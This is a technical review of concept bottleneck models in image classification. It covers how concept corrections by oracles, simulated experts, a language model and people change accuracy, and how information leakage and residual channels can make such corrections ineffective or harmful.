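Corrections can raise a model's accuracy substantially and still leave it below an ordinary classifier that receives none. Whether the model catches up depends on the classifier chosen for comparison. Galliamov and colleagues report 91.9% accuracy for their ordinary classifier on CUB, so corrections must add about 21 points to their soft joint model to match it. In Koh and colleagues' comparison on the same dataset, the joint model was only 2.4 points behind.

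## Does it matter which concepts are corrected, and by whom?

Researchers usually plot an intervention curve by correcting concepts in random order and taking every correction from the dataset, so the corrector never makes a mistake. A person with a minute per picture can check only a few concepts and will get some of them wrong.

### Rules for choosing a concept

Shin and colleagues compared six rules for deciding which concept to correct first. The table applies them to the gull photographed against the light, which the model had labelled an albatross. The gull's scores were 0.9 for the hooked bill, 0.3 for the white crown and 0.6 for the yellow bill.

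| Rule | Corrects first the concept | First choice for the gull | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | drawn by chance | any of the three | gull in one case out of three |
| Uncertainty | whose score is closest to 0.5 | yellow bill | albatross |
| Contribution | that adds most to the species scores | hooked bill | albatross |
| Expected change | whose correction would move the label probabilities most | white crown | gull |
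| Expected certainty | whose correction would make the label most certain | white crown | gull |
| Largest error | whose score is furthest from the true value | white crown | gull |

The expected-change rule works without knowing the true value. It tries both possible values of concept $j$ and weights each by the model's own score:

$$s_j = (1-\hat{c}_j)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{j=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_j\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{j=1} \,\|\, \hat{y}\big),$$

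where $\hat{y}$ holds the current label probabilities and $\hat{y}_{j=0}$ and $\hat{y}_{j=1}$ those with the concept set to absent or present. For the gull, with the two species scores turned into probabilities in the usual way (a softmax), this gives about 0.095 for the crown, 0.040 for the hooked bill and 0.026 for the yellow bill.

One gull doesn't show which rule is best, but on CUB the uncertainty rule halved the error after 12 corrections, while random order took 43. After 20 corrections, the uncertainty rule had lowered the error by more than 16 percentage points and random order by less than 4. The advantage was smaller when the researchers corrected whole groups of concepts. Halving the error then took 7 of the 28 groups with the uncertainty rule and 11 in random order.

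The largest-error rule did extremely well on every dataset, but it needs the true values, so it is useful only as a benchmark for the others. The contribution rule multiplies each concept's score by its weight, so it will tend to skip concepts that the model wrongly scored near 0. With groups of concepts, it did no better than random order.

No rule was best in every test. On the SkinCon skin disease photographs, the expected-change rule did better than the other usable rules, but its lead over random order was smaller than the uncertainty rule's lead on CUB. The expected-certainty rule did worse than random order on bottleneck models with sequential or joint training. In artificial data, it was the best usable rule when classes came in groups of ten with similar concept values, but it did worse than random order when each class had its own concept values. A researcher who compares two models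 with one selection rule may therefore be measuring how well the rule suits each model.

Computing time is rarely a reason to prefer the random order. The expected-change rule runs the label predictor $2k+2$ times for $k$ concepts, or 226 times for CUB, but these runs take far less time than an expert needs to look at a bird. A better way to save the expert's time is to divide the corrections unevenly among pictures. Shin and colleagues gained more from a fixed number of corrections when they pooled them over a batch than when they gave every picture the same number.

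To decide which concepts to correct first, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a few shallow decision trees to imitate the label predictor, using concepts rounded to present or absent. For each picture, the trees yield combinations of up to three concepts, which the method ranks by how unevenly they affect the class scores. On CUB and TravelingBirds, this ranking beat one based on the weights of a linear label predictor. On two text datasets, the weight-based ranking did worse than random order at turning wrong answers into right ones, though the test covered only a small set of texts that the researchers annotated by hand.

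Past corrections can also guide new ones. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* adds a memory of the model's known mistakes. If a new picture resembles one the model got wrong, the method flags the new picture for checking or reuses the earlier correction without asking a person.

### When to stop

Checking more concepts can cost more than it saves. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with Sudoku boards that a model had to accept or reject. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block contained every digit once. The model decided the boards it was sure about and passed the others to a person, who checked concepts one at a time, starting with the highest value of

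$$\hat{q}_k\,(1-\hat{q}_k)\,\big|\,h_{k=1} - h_{k=0}\,\big|,$$

where $\hat{q}_k$ is the predicted probability of concept $k$ and $h$ the resulting probability that the board is valid. This rule combines uncertainty about the concept with its effect on the label. (For the gull, it would also pick the crown.)

With legible digits, one check settled 19% of the boards the model had left undecided, three checks settled 35%, and all 27 settled 61%. The researchers subtracted the share of concepts the person had to check from the share of boards settled without a full review. By this measure, three checks per board were best, and checking all 27 saved less work than checking none. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact number matters less than the rise and fall in savings as checks increase.

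### Brain tumours and a random order that does harm

In a medical model, correcting concepts in a random order gave worse results than correcting none. Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a bottleneck model that compares two brain scans of a patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive tumour. It estimates the tumour's size in each scan, calculates the changes using fixed clinical formulas, and predicts one of four outcomes, from complete response to progression. The data were 361 pairs of scans from a collection of 91 patients.

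Tarek and colleagues score the model by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, combines precision and recall, and counts the four outcomes equally. The model scored 0.48 before any correction. When they corrected the most helpful concepts first, the score rose over about five corrections and then levelled off, but when they corrected concepts at random, it fell below the starting score after more than two. Averaged over one to eight corrections, the score was 0.576 with the most helpful concepts first and 0.392 with random corrections. They attribute the fall to inconsistent concept states, such as a corrected tumour size next to an uncorrected percentage change.

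For the informed order, the researchers ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one alone had raised the score in the same part of the data. A doctor couldn't use this order because it requires the true concept values and outcomes, but it shows how much a perfect ranking could gain.

A separate run in the paper's appendix, with up to six corrections, also casts doubt on the rise. Correcting concepts in random order again lowers the score, from 0.481 to 0.392, but the informed order leaves it at 0.481 throughout. The evidence that random corrections do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that informed ones help.

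### Perfect, expert and machine correctors

Skirzyński and colleagues varied who made the corrections while keeping the model and the selection rule the same. Their pictures show cartoon robots of two made-up types, Glorps and Drents, and the concepts are body parts such as round heads or pointy feet. They corrected a robot's concepts only if the model's scores implied a more than 20% chance that the correction would change the label.

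The corrections came from three sources. The first always supplied the true value. The second, the "expert", was a simulation that was right 80% of the time on every concept. The third was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which received a sharper picture of the robot than the bottleneck model did.

| How body parts decide the type | Corrections per robot | Before | Perfect | Simulated expert | Language model |
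|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three parts matter, Drents are rare | at most one | 83.9% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 84.7% |
| many parts matter, types equally common | at most one | 84.5% | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| many parts matter, types equally common | up to all seven | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

The baseline for the top row is always answering "Glorp", which would score 87.5% because 87.5% of those robots are Glorps. The model scored lower than that both before corrections and with the language model's help. For the other two rows, the baseline is an ordinary neural network without concepts, which scored 88%. The bottleneck model barely beat that network with one correction from the simulated expert and scored below it with more.

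Extra corrections by a fallible corrector can do harm because they also overwrite values that were right. Corrections reduce concept errors on average only if the corrector is wrong less often than the model on those concepts. Correcting only the most doubtful concept usually meets that condition, but correcting all seven also replaces some values that the model gets right more than 80% of the time.

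Overall accuracy was a poor guide to a corrector's usefulness. The language model was right about as often as the simulated expert, roughly 80% of the time, yet it recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, against the expert's 42%. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, where it did no better than chance. The bottleneck model couldn't recognise knees either, so this was the concept that most often needed correcting.

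Swapping only the two correctors' answers about knees swapped their results. In the setting of the table's middle row, the language model's corrections then gave 88.5% and the expert's gave 84.0%. Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025, and a newer one might well recognise the knees. But selection rules would still favour concepts that are hard for the bottleneck model, and these may also be hard for whoever corrects them.

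### A model that barely reacts

Even a perfect corrector had almost no effect on ProbCBM. In this design, a correction replaces the vector (list of numbers) computed from the picture for a concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". When Drents were rare, ProbCBM answered "Glorp" for every robot and so scored 87.5%. Its score was the same after at most one correction from any of the three correctors. With up to three perfect corrections, it scored 87.2%, and only correcting every concept raised it to 91.6%.

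Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to how the model learns the two vectors. Training adjusts them to agree with the concept predictor, which did no better than chance on two of the three body parts that decided the type. The "present" and "absent" vectors for those two parts were nearly identical, so swapping them hardly changed the label predictor's input.

The concept embedding model also has a vector for each value, but its training includes random corrections, so errors in the label push the two vectors apart. One perfect correction raised its accuracy from 86.4% to 93.2%. ProbCBM's flat curve therefore comes from its training and doesn't mean that the body parts were irrelevant or that the model had no errors left to fix.

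### People as correctors

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, measured how a model's accuracy changes when people correct its concepts. Participants with dermatology expertise worked on skin images, and lay people worked on a version of Blackjack. They made two or three corrections per example on average. These corrections lowered the model's accuracy in the expert study and in the lay study with an accurate model. They raised it only with an inaccurate model.

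In the expert study, the corrected concept values matched or exceeded the model's own in precision and recall, but the labels still got worse. This would be expected if the model weights concepts differently from a person, as Furby and colleagues had suspected beforehand. The lay study had only 13 participants per condition, and they used sliders to set present-or-absent concepts, which may have added noise.

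A larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), measured the decisions people made with a model's help. It analysed data from 705 participants in two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as time pressure. In the other, 342 people distinguished two kinds of sparrow, with concepts such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items.

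The researchers assigned participants to one of four kinds of support:

| Support | Correct decisions, emails | Correct decisions, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| the model's label | 81% | 79% |
| label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, people who could change the concepts did better than people without support. Their lead over people who received only the label was not statistically reliable, and they did about as well as people who could see the concepts but not change them. So most of the gain in the table comes from the label and perhaps from seeing the concepts.

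About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (36% with emails, 35% with sparrows). With sparrows, those who did change concepts got 86% of decisions right, reliably more than the 79% with the label alone. People were also right more often on the sparrows where they changed a concept (88%) than on the others (79%). Neither comparison showed a benefit with emails.

Those who used the option may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation should then have helped with emails too. That is a fair point, but motivation could still matter more for unfamiliar birds. The sparrow experiment also excluded 38% of its participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of the 196 people who failed a check were in the group without support.

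People changed concepts more often when the model had them wrong, but they missed most of the errors. They changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones for sparrows, and 22% and 9% for emails. If a share $w$ of the model's concept values is wrong, changes at the sparrow rates leave fewer wrong values than before only if

$$0.33\,w > 0.05\,(1-w),$$

or $w$ above about 13%. At the email rates, the threshold is about 29%. This is only a rough calculation, because some people may have changed a value just to see what the model would answer. Whether an email creates time pressure is also partly a matter of opinion, so some of the changes that count as mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

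### What an oracle curve predicts

If even perfect corrections leave the label unchanged, as with ProbCBM, real people are unlikely to improve it by correcting concepts. A steep oracle curve, which is based on perfect corrections, shows that accurate corrections would help, but not that people will make them. An oracle fixes every wrong value it selects and never makes a correct one wrong, while the sparrow participants fixed a third.

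Oracle curves can also exaggerate the differences between models. In the robot study, when many body parts determined the type and the models received at most one perfect correction, the ordinary bottleneck model beat the three other concept-based designs by 4 to 7 points. When the language model made the corrections instead, all four scored between 82% and 84%.

A person working with a model can be more accurate than the model itself, because the person can overrule its label. When the model mislabelled a sparrow, participants who changed concepts still chose the right species 65% of the time.

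On CUB, an oracle and a careful person may disagree about the right correction, because concept values are set per species, not per photograph. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but Shin and colleagues point out that some photographs show black terns with white underparts. The oracle would still correct the concept to "black", while a person would correct it to "white", and the person's correction can make the model predict the wrong species.

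## Why can correcting a concept leave the answer unchanged or make it worse?

A correction can fail even when the right value is undisputed. Corrections had little effect on ProbCBM because its vectors for "present" and "absent" were nearly identical. In the same robot test, Skirzyński and colleagues found that making at most one perfect correction per robot lowered the accuracy of an energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and label fit together, from 86.9% to 83.4%. The same intervention improved the ordinary bottleneck model.

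### Scores that carry more than their concept

Suppose a model has to tell western gulls from herring gulls, and its only concept is "white crown". Both species have white crowns, so the true value is 1 for both, but the model's predicted scores may still differ. The concept predictor might give western gulls about 0.95 and herring gulls about 0.75 (invented numbers), perhaps because a western gull's darker back makes the white head stand out. The label predictor can then learn to answer "western gull" for any score above 0.85. If someone corrects a herring gull's score from 0.75 to 1, the model's answer changes from "herring gull" to "western gull", which is wrong.

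Concept scores can carry extra information about the label, even if the concepts have nothing to do with it. This is called information leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no 4s or 5s. They trained one network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and another to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Both concepts were absent from every picture, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores reflect how much a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, and that differs between digits. The first network never received the odd-or-even labels, so sequential training doesn't prevent leakage.

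Joint training can encode a missing concept in the scores of the other concepts. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had only two. The true values of those two predicted the label with an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two scores also helped to predict the missing concept (AUC of about 0.75). *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) distinguishes leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts and finds both in concept embedding models.

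Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would probably have prevented the digit result, but the pattern of present and absent concepts can still identify a species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained bottleneck models on CUB and then fitted a simple classifier to the models' concept scores. With species-level concept labels, this classifier named the right species for 69.0% of pictures from soft scores and 68.5% from rounded ones. With concept labels for each picture, rounding lowered accuracy more, from 57.2% to 52.1%.

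All of these figures are well above the accuracy that the annotated attributes support. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the true attributes of each picture, the best one named the right species 37.5% of the time. A network could exceed this using the attributes alone, because a single online worker annotated each picture and made mistakes, and the network may detect shades that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. But the gap is large, and another of their experiments suggests that most of the extra information came from outside the patch that showed the attribute. When they restricted the concept predictor to small patches of the picture, the accuracy recoverable from its scores fell from 72% to 43%.

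Such scores make corrections unreliable. If the score for "curved beak" really tracks the look of the whole species, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence of the species. A person who looks at the beak and enters a 1 is supplying a number with a different meaning. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument but did not test corrections.

### How much extra information the concept layer holds

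*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* puts the general problem simply: training requires each score to predict its concept, but doesn't require it to contain nothing else. To measure the extra information, the paper leaves some known factors out of the concept set and checks how well a classifier can recover them. For a left-out factor $n$, true concepts $c$ and the model's concept layer $z$, it estimates

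$$\frac{H(n \mid c) - H(n \mid c, z)}{H(n)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is the share of the uncertainty about $n$ that the concept layer removes beyond what the true concepts already reveal.

The table gives this share for Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes labeled by object shape, and for CUB, where the paper used about half of the attribute groups as concepts.

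| Model | Scenes: floor and wall colour | Scenes: orientation | Scenes: label accuracy | Birds: left-out attributes | Birds: label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network, no concepts | 45.5% | 42.7% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| ordinary bottleneck | 18.1% | 20.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| concept embedding | 15.8% | 40.9% | 100% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| energy-based | 47.1% | 46.4% | 100% | 4.5% | 77.1% |
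| minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

In the drawn scenes, the concepts carry almost no information about the shape. Two designs that pass only present-or-absent values to the label predictor scored 29.7%, so the ordinary bottleneck model's 100% must come almost entirely from information outside its named concepts. On the birds, the first four models differ by less than the variation between training runs, so the table is weak evidence that concept embeddings leak more than other designs on real photographs.

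The paper itself proposes the minimal bottleneck model in the last row. An added penalty pulls each concept's score towards one fixed value if the concept is present (3 in the paper) and another if it is absent (−3). This forces other information out of the scores. It also fixes the value a correction should write in, so the model doesn't need the percentile rule. However, the model is less accurate whenever the concepts don't determine the label.

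In the paper's experiments, ordinary bottleneck models sometimes made more errors after many concept corrections. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty improved the most with corrections. On AwA2, where every model held little extra information, corrections worked about equally well for all of them. These results fit the view that leakage interferes with corrections, as does the smoother curve that Galliamov and colleagues obtained with their penalty.

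### Answers that go around the concepts

Some designs deliberately give the label predictor more than the named concepts. In a toy hybrid model, one unnamed number $r$ joins the two familiar concepts as a residual channel:

- western gull = 1 × (hooked seabird bill) + 2 × (white crown) + 5 × $r$
- black-footed albatross = 2 × (hooked seabird bill) − 5 × $r$

Suppose a gull photographed far out at sea gets 0.9 for the bill, 0.2 for the crown and −0.5 for $r$, because the network has learned to link open ocean with albatrosses. The gull class scores −1.2 and the albatross class 4.3. Correcting both concepts to 1 changes the scores to 0.5 and 4.5, so the label is still "albatross". The crown affects the scores, but $r$ affects them more, and the correction doesn't change $r$.

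Researchers add such channels because many concept sets are incomplete, meaning they don't contain all the information needed to determine the label. A model restricted to an incomplete set loses accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues point out that models that add concepts to an already trained network usually need a residual connection to be competitive, but training on concept labels has no influence over what passes through that connection.

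Concept embedding models have no separate channel, but the list of numbers that represents each concept, its embedding, can hold other information. Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of such a model's accuracy its visible concept scores can explain. With species-level labels, the model was right for 76.9% of pictures, and a classifier that used only the visible scores was right for 69.7%. With labels for each picture, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. A classifier that used the full embeddings matched the model almost exactly, so the missing information was in the embeddings. A user who checks every visible score would therefore miss some of the information that decides the label.

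One response is to let corrections reach the residual channel. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate how the unnamed numbers vary together with the concept scores. Correcting the crown then also shifts $r$ by the expected amount, much as the module by Hoffmann and colleagues shifts related concepts. The method works only if the unnamed numbers depend moderately on the concepts. If they are independent, nothing shifts, and if they depend too strongly, they repeat the concepts. Marcou and colleagues report better accuracy than competing designs on birds with 22 of the usual 112 concepts and on AwA2 with 9 of 85, and corrections remain effective. However, the result is harder to interpret as a test of what the model relies on, because part of the gain from correcting the crown now comes through the unnamed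 numbers.

### Random strings as concepts

Many recent bottleneck models take their concept scores from a CLIP-type model, so nobody has to annotate pictures. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested such models with concept names unrelated to the pictures. One set was random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and another was words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. The models still labelled more than 85% of pictures correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

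The reason is simple algebra. In these models, a matrix $W_c$ turns the picture's features $h$ into concept scores, and a second matrix $W_f$ turns the scores into a label. Together they compute

$$W_f\,(W_c\,h) = (W_f W_c)\,h = W h,$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the features. If the set of concepts is large enough, the concept layer loses little on the way, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 features that their network, a ResNet-50, produces.

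They then added a non-linear step to the concept predictor, so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. Accuracy with random strings fell by roughly 25 points to around 60%, while accuracy with relevant concepts stayed at about 85%. The meaning of the concepts now mattered, but 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so a good deal of leakage remained.

A linear model like this still responds to corrections, because the researcher changes the numbers between the two matrices, but the response may have nothing to do with the concept's name. Tapli and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare relevant concepts with irrelevant ones, since a model that does equally well with both isn't using what the names mean.

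### Combinations that never occurred in training

Corrections can do harm without any leakage or residual channel. Suppose that in the training pictures the score for "white crown" always equals the score for "white nape". The label predictor might learn

- western gull = 5 × (white crown) − 3 × (white nape)

and a fixed score of 1 for the rival species. For equal scores, this works exactly like 1 × crown + 1 × nape, so the training pictures can't show that the weights are odd.

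Now a gull in shadow gets 0.3 for both concepts.

| Corrected | Crown | Nape | Gull | Rival | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | rival |
| nape | 0.3 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | rival |
| nape and crown | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | gull |

The first correction moves the model further from the right answer, even though the new value is true. The second correction fixes this. Correcting the crown first would have brought the gull to 4.1 at once. Real networks are rarely this simple, but many bird attributes occur together, so correcting only one of them could have the same effect. A hybrid model adds another mismatch, between the corrected concepts and the unnamed numbers, which stay the same.

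### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept sets are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage can't be accurate. For example, a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles if scales aren't among them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* accepts the same loss of accuracy as a sign that the model has stopped using information it shouldn't. The two papers disagree partly about what these models are for, and partly about whether leakage has to spoil corrections.

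Espinosa Zarlenga thinks it doesn't, as long as two conditions hold. For a hybrid model with concept scores $\hat{C}$ and unnamed numbers $R$, they are roughly

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{sufficiency:}\quad & I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),\\
\text{localisation:}\quad & I(Y; \hat{C}_i \mid R, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),
\end{aligned}$$

where $X$ is the picture, $Y$ the label, $C$ the true concepts, and $-i$ means all concepts except number $i$. A bar means "given": $I(Y; R \mid C)$ is what $R$ reveals about the label to someone who already knows the concepts.

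Suppose the species depends on crown colour, which is a concept, and leg colour, which isn't. Sufficiency requires the unnamed numbers $R$ to contain whatever else the picture shows about the species, here the leg colour. Localisation requires the information about the crown to be only in the crown's score. If $R$ also contained the crown colour, the score would add no information, and correcting it would have little effect.

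To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong labels when every concept has its true value, here called the endpoint loss:

$$L_{\text{end}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(C, R),\, Y\big)\big].$$

Under ideal assumptions, minimising it is equivalent to sufficiency. The case for localisation is more conjectural, because it rests on the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions. Reading the crown from its own score is simpler than storing it a second time among the unnamed numbers.

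On CUB with 22 concepts, a hybrid model with 500 unnamed numbers hardly responded to corrections when trained without the endpoint loss. With the loss, its accuracy rose as concepts were corrected. Before any correction, it classified 73.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck model that predicted the concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in these two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the endpoint loss, the hybrid model shared 2.01 with the independent model.

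This shows that leakage and useful corrections can coexist. The comparison of weights is less persuasive as evidence that the models reach their answers in the same way, because it covers only the five largest weights, and 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid model's 26-point lead must come mostly from its unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that no property of the concept scores can guarantee that corrections will help, because the result depends on how the label predictor uses the scores.

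Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be useful when the concept set is incomplete, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. They count CUB as incomplete, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga treats its full set of 112 concepts as complete. Both are right, but about different labels, because the species-level concept values identify every species while the values for each picture don't.

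### A proof that the two conditions allow harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, a group that includes Espinosa Zarlenga, tested whether the conditions are enough. They define intervention harm as a rise in the model's average loss after corrections. If $L_S$ is the loss with the concepts in $S$ set to their true values, then

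$$\text{harm}(S) = L_S - L_{\varnothing}.$$

Harm with every concept corrected is endpoint harm, and harm with only some of them corrected is partial harm.

They prove that, however small the tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ and however large the number $M$, there is a model that satisfies localisation exactly and misses sufficiency by less than $\varepsilon$, yet correcting its concept raises the average squared error by more than $M$.

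The proof constructs such a model. One named concept $C$ and one unnamed factor $U$ are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is the number $Y = C + bU$ for some $b$ greater than 1. The concept predictor's value $\hat{C}$ is wrong with a small probability $p$. The trick lies in the residual. It doesn't store $U$ itself, only whether $U$ differs from $\hat{C}$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } U \neq \hat{C},\\ 0 & \text{if } U = \hat{C}.\end{cases}$$

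The label predictor infers $U$ by comparing $R$ with the concept value. Suppose $b = 10$, $C = 1$ and $U = 1$, so the right answer is 11, but the concept predictor wrongly outputs 0.

| | Concept value | $R$ | Inferred $U$ | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| after correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The correction fixes the concept but does not change $R$, so the label predictor now gets the unnamed factor wrong. The average squared error over all cases rises from $p$ to $b^2 p$. A small $p$ keeps the model close to sufficiency, and a large enough $b$ makes the harm arbitrarily large. Localisation holds because $R$ alone contains no information about the concept value.

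The theorem is about the conditions, not the training method. A residual that stored $U$ directly would come just as close to meeting both conditions, and corrections would then remove every error, so the conditions don't distinguish a safe model from a harmful one. The endpoint loss would be lower for the safe one. The harm can grow without limit only because the label is a number. Correction changes the size of the errors, but the share of wrong answers stays at $p$. The theorem also doesn't cover models that meet sufficiency exactly.

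### Harm on the way to a good endpoint

Verghese and colleagues then tried the endpoint loss on birds. They drew 80 sets of 50 attributes from CUB's 312, chosen to vary in how incomplete they were, and used the labels for each picture. For each set they trained three hybrid models with 32 unnamed numbers: one with no special loss, one with the endpoint loss, and one with the endpoint loss and a new monotonic loss. They corrected every model's concepts in the same 512 random orders.

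Correcting all 50 concepts made the models without a special loss slightly worse on average, by 0.0198. The endpoint loss turned this into a small gain of 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss was above its starting value at some point before the end. The monotonic loss targets exactly this. During training it picks a random set $S$ of corrected concepts and one further concept $i$, and penalises any rise caused by correcting $i$ as well:

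$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the loss on one picture with the concepts in $S$ corrected. Only the label predictor and the unnamed numbers adapt to this penalty, so the model can't reduce it by altering its concept predictions. With it, the share of orders with a harmful state fell to 51.4%, and the largest harm along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average. Accuracy before any correction was about 78% for all three kinds of model.

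The percentages make the harm sound worse than it is on average, because a state counts as harmful if its loss exceeds the starting value by more than a hundred-millionth. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability given to the right species by about half a percent of its value in a typical picture. But these are averages over 2,374 test pictures, so much larger rises on some pictures could be cancelled out by gains on others.

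Some of the harm may also come from faulty labels. The "true" values are the judgements of one online worker per picture, so a correction introduced a mistake wherever the model's own score was better. But faulty labels alone would not explain why harm increased as the concept set became less complete, both here and in artificial data without such mistakes. Correcting concepts in random order is another limit, since a person would choose them for a reason and would probably correct related ones together.

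### What flat, rising and dipping curves can mean

If accuracy stays flat as concepts are corrected, the residual channel may outweigh the concepts, as with the gull at sea, or the model may have few errors left to fix. Setting concepts to deliberately wrong values, as Huang and colleagues also did, helps to tell these two cases apart. Average accuracy can also stay flat because the corrections fix some answers but cause as many new errors.

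A rising curve shows that the label depends to some extent on the concept values, but the label may also depend heavily on other information. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model had a rising curve and still got much of its accuracy from 500 unnamed numbers. On CUB with species-level concept values, the curve may rise only because the corrections gradually reveal the species.

When accuracy dips as concepts are corrected, whether it later recovers helps identify the cause. The prediction for the gull with the mismatched crown and nape got worse after one correction and was right after two, which suggests that an unfamiliar combination of concept values caused the dip. Correcting related concepts together should shrink such a dip. If accuracy is still below its starting point after every concept has been set to its "true" value, the corrections have probably overwritten leaked information or no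 longer match the residual, unless the "true" values are unreliable. Averaging the curve over many correction orders can hide both kinds of dip, because a concept that hurts accuracy when corrected early may help when corrected late.

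## What do the two tests show when applied to the same models?

Background masking and concept intervention test different halves of a bottleneck model, so running both on the same models is informative. Huang and colleagues ran both tests on three models, using CUB, AwA2 and CelebA. Other researchers have combined the tests, for example by correcting concepts on pictures whose background or quality had changed.

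### Three models under both tests

All three of Huang's models use a ResNet-18 to process the picture. One is an ordinary bottleneck model, one is a concept embedding model, and the third is an ordinary bottleneck model trained with an extra penalty on its convolutional filters.

The idea behind the penalty is that a concept such as "red wing" should rest on one group of filters that work together. If the evidence for it is scattered over many groups that also respond to other things, the sky could easily affect the score. The researchers sort the filters into 16 groups by how similarly they respond to the pictures, then add this term to the training loss:

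$$L_g = -\sum_{k=1}^{16} \frac{\text{similarity within group } k}{\text{similarity between group } k \text{ and all other filters}}.$$

Minimising it makes the filters in a group respond more alike and the groups less alike. It doesn't assign concepts to groups.

They also compute a "concept integrity" score from 0 to 1, which is high if each group responds mainly to one concept and the filters for each concept are mainly in one group. On CUB it was 0.50 for the ordinary model, 0.36 for the embedding model and 0.62 for the regularised one. For regularised models the score fell from 0.69 with 8 groups to 0.38 with 64, so it is useful only for comparing models with the same number of groups.

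The table gives the masking results. The drops in points are simple subtractions, and the relative drops are those that Huang and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy, full → masked | Label accuracy, full → masked | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ordinary | 90.8% → 85.3% | 65.3% → 36.0% | 29.3 | 44.9% |
| CUB | embedding | 91.5% → 86.1% | 68.8% → 35.4% | 33.4 | 48.5% |
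| CUB | regularised | 90.6% → 85.7% | 68.7% → 40.2% | 28.5 | 41.5% |
| AwA2 | ordinary | 93.3% → 90.2% | 75.4% → 45.2% | 30.2 | 40.0% |
| AwA2 | embedding | 94.1% → 91.2% | 77.4% → 37.1% | 40.3 | 52.1% |
| AwA2 | regularised | 93.5% → 90.9% | 75.9% → 54.2% | 21.7 | 28.6% |
| CelebA | ordinary | 91.1% → 87.5% | 51.2% → 30.0% | 21.2 | 41.3% |
| CelebA | embedding | 91.3% → 88.3% | 53.2% → 26.8% | 26.4 | 49.7% |
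| CelebA | regularised | 91.3% → 88.8% | 53.2% → 37.0% | 16.2 | 30.4% |

On every dataset, the regularised model lost the least label accuracy and the embedding model lost the most.

### Points, percentages and repeated runs

A relative drop is the lost accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so a model that starts higher gets a smaller relative drop for the same loss. This accounts for most of the regularised model's advantage on CUB. Its relative drop is 3.4 percentage points smaller than the ordinary model's, but it lost only 0.8 points less accuracy. If it had lost as much accuracy as the ordinary model, its relative drop would still have been 42.6%, compared with 44.9% for the ordinary model.

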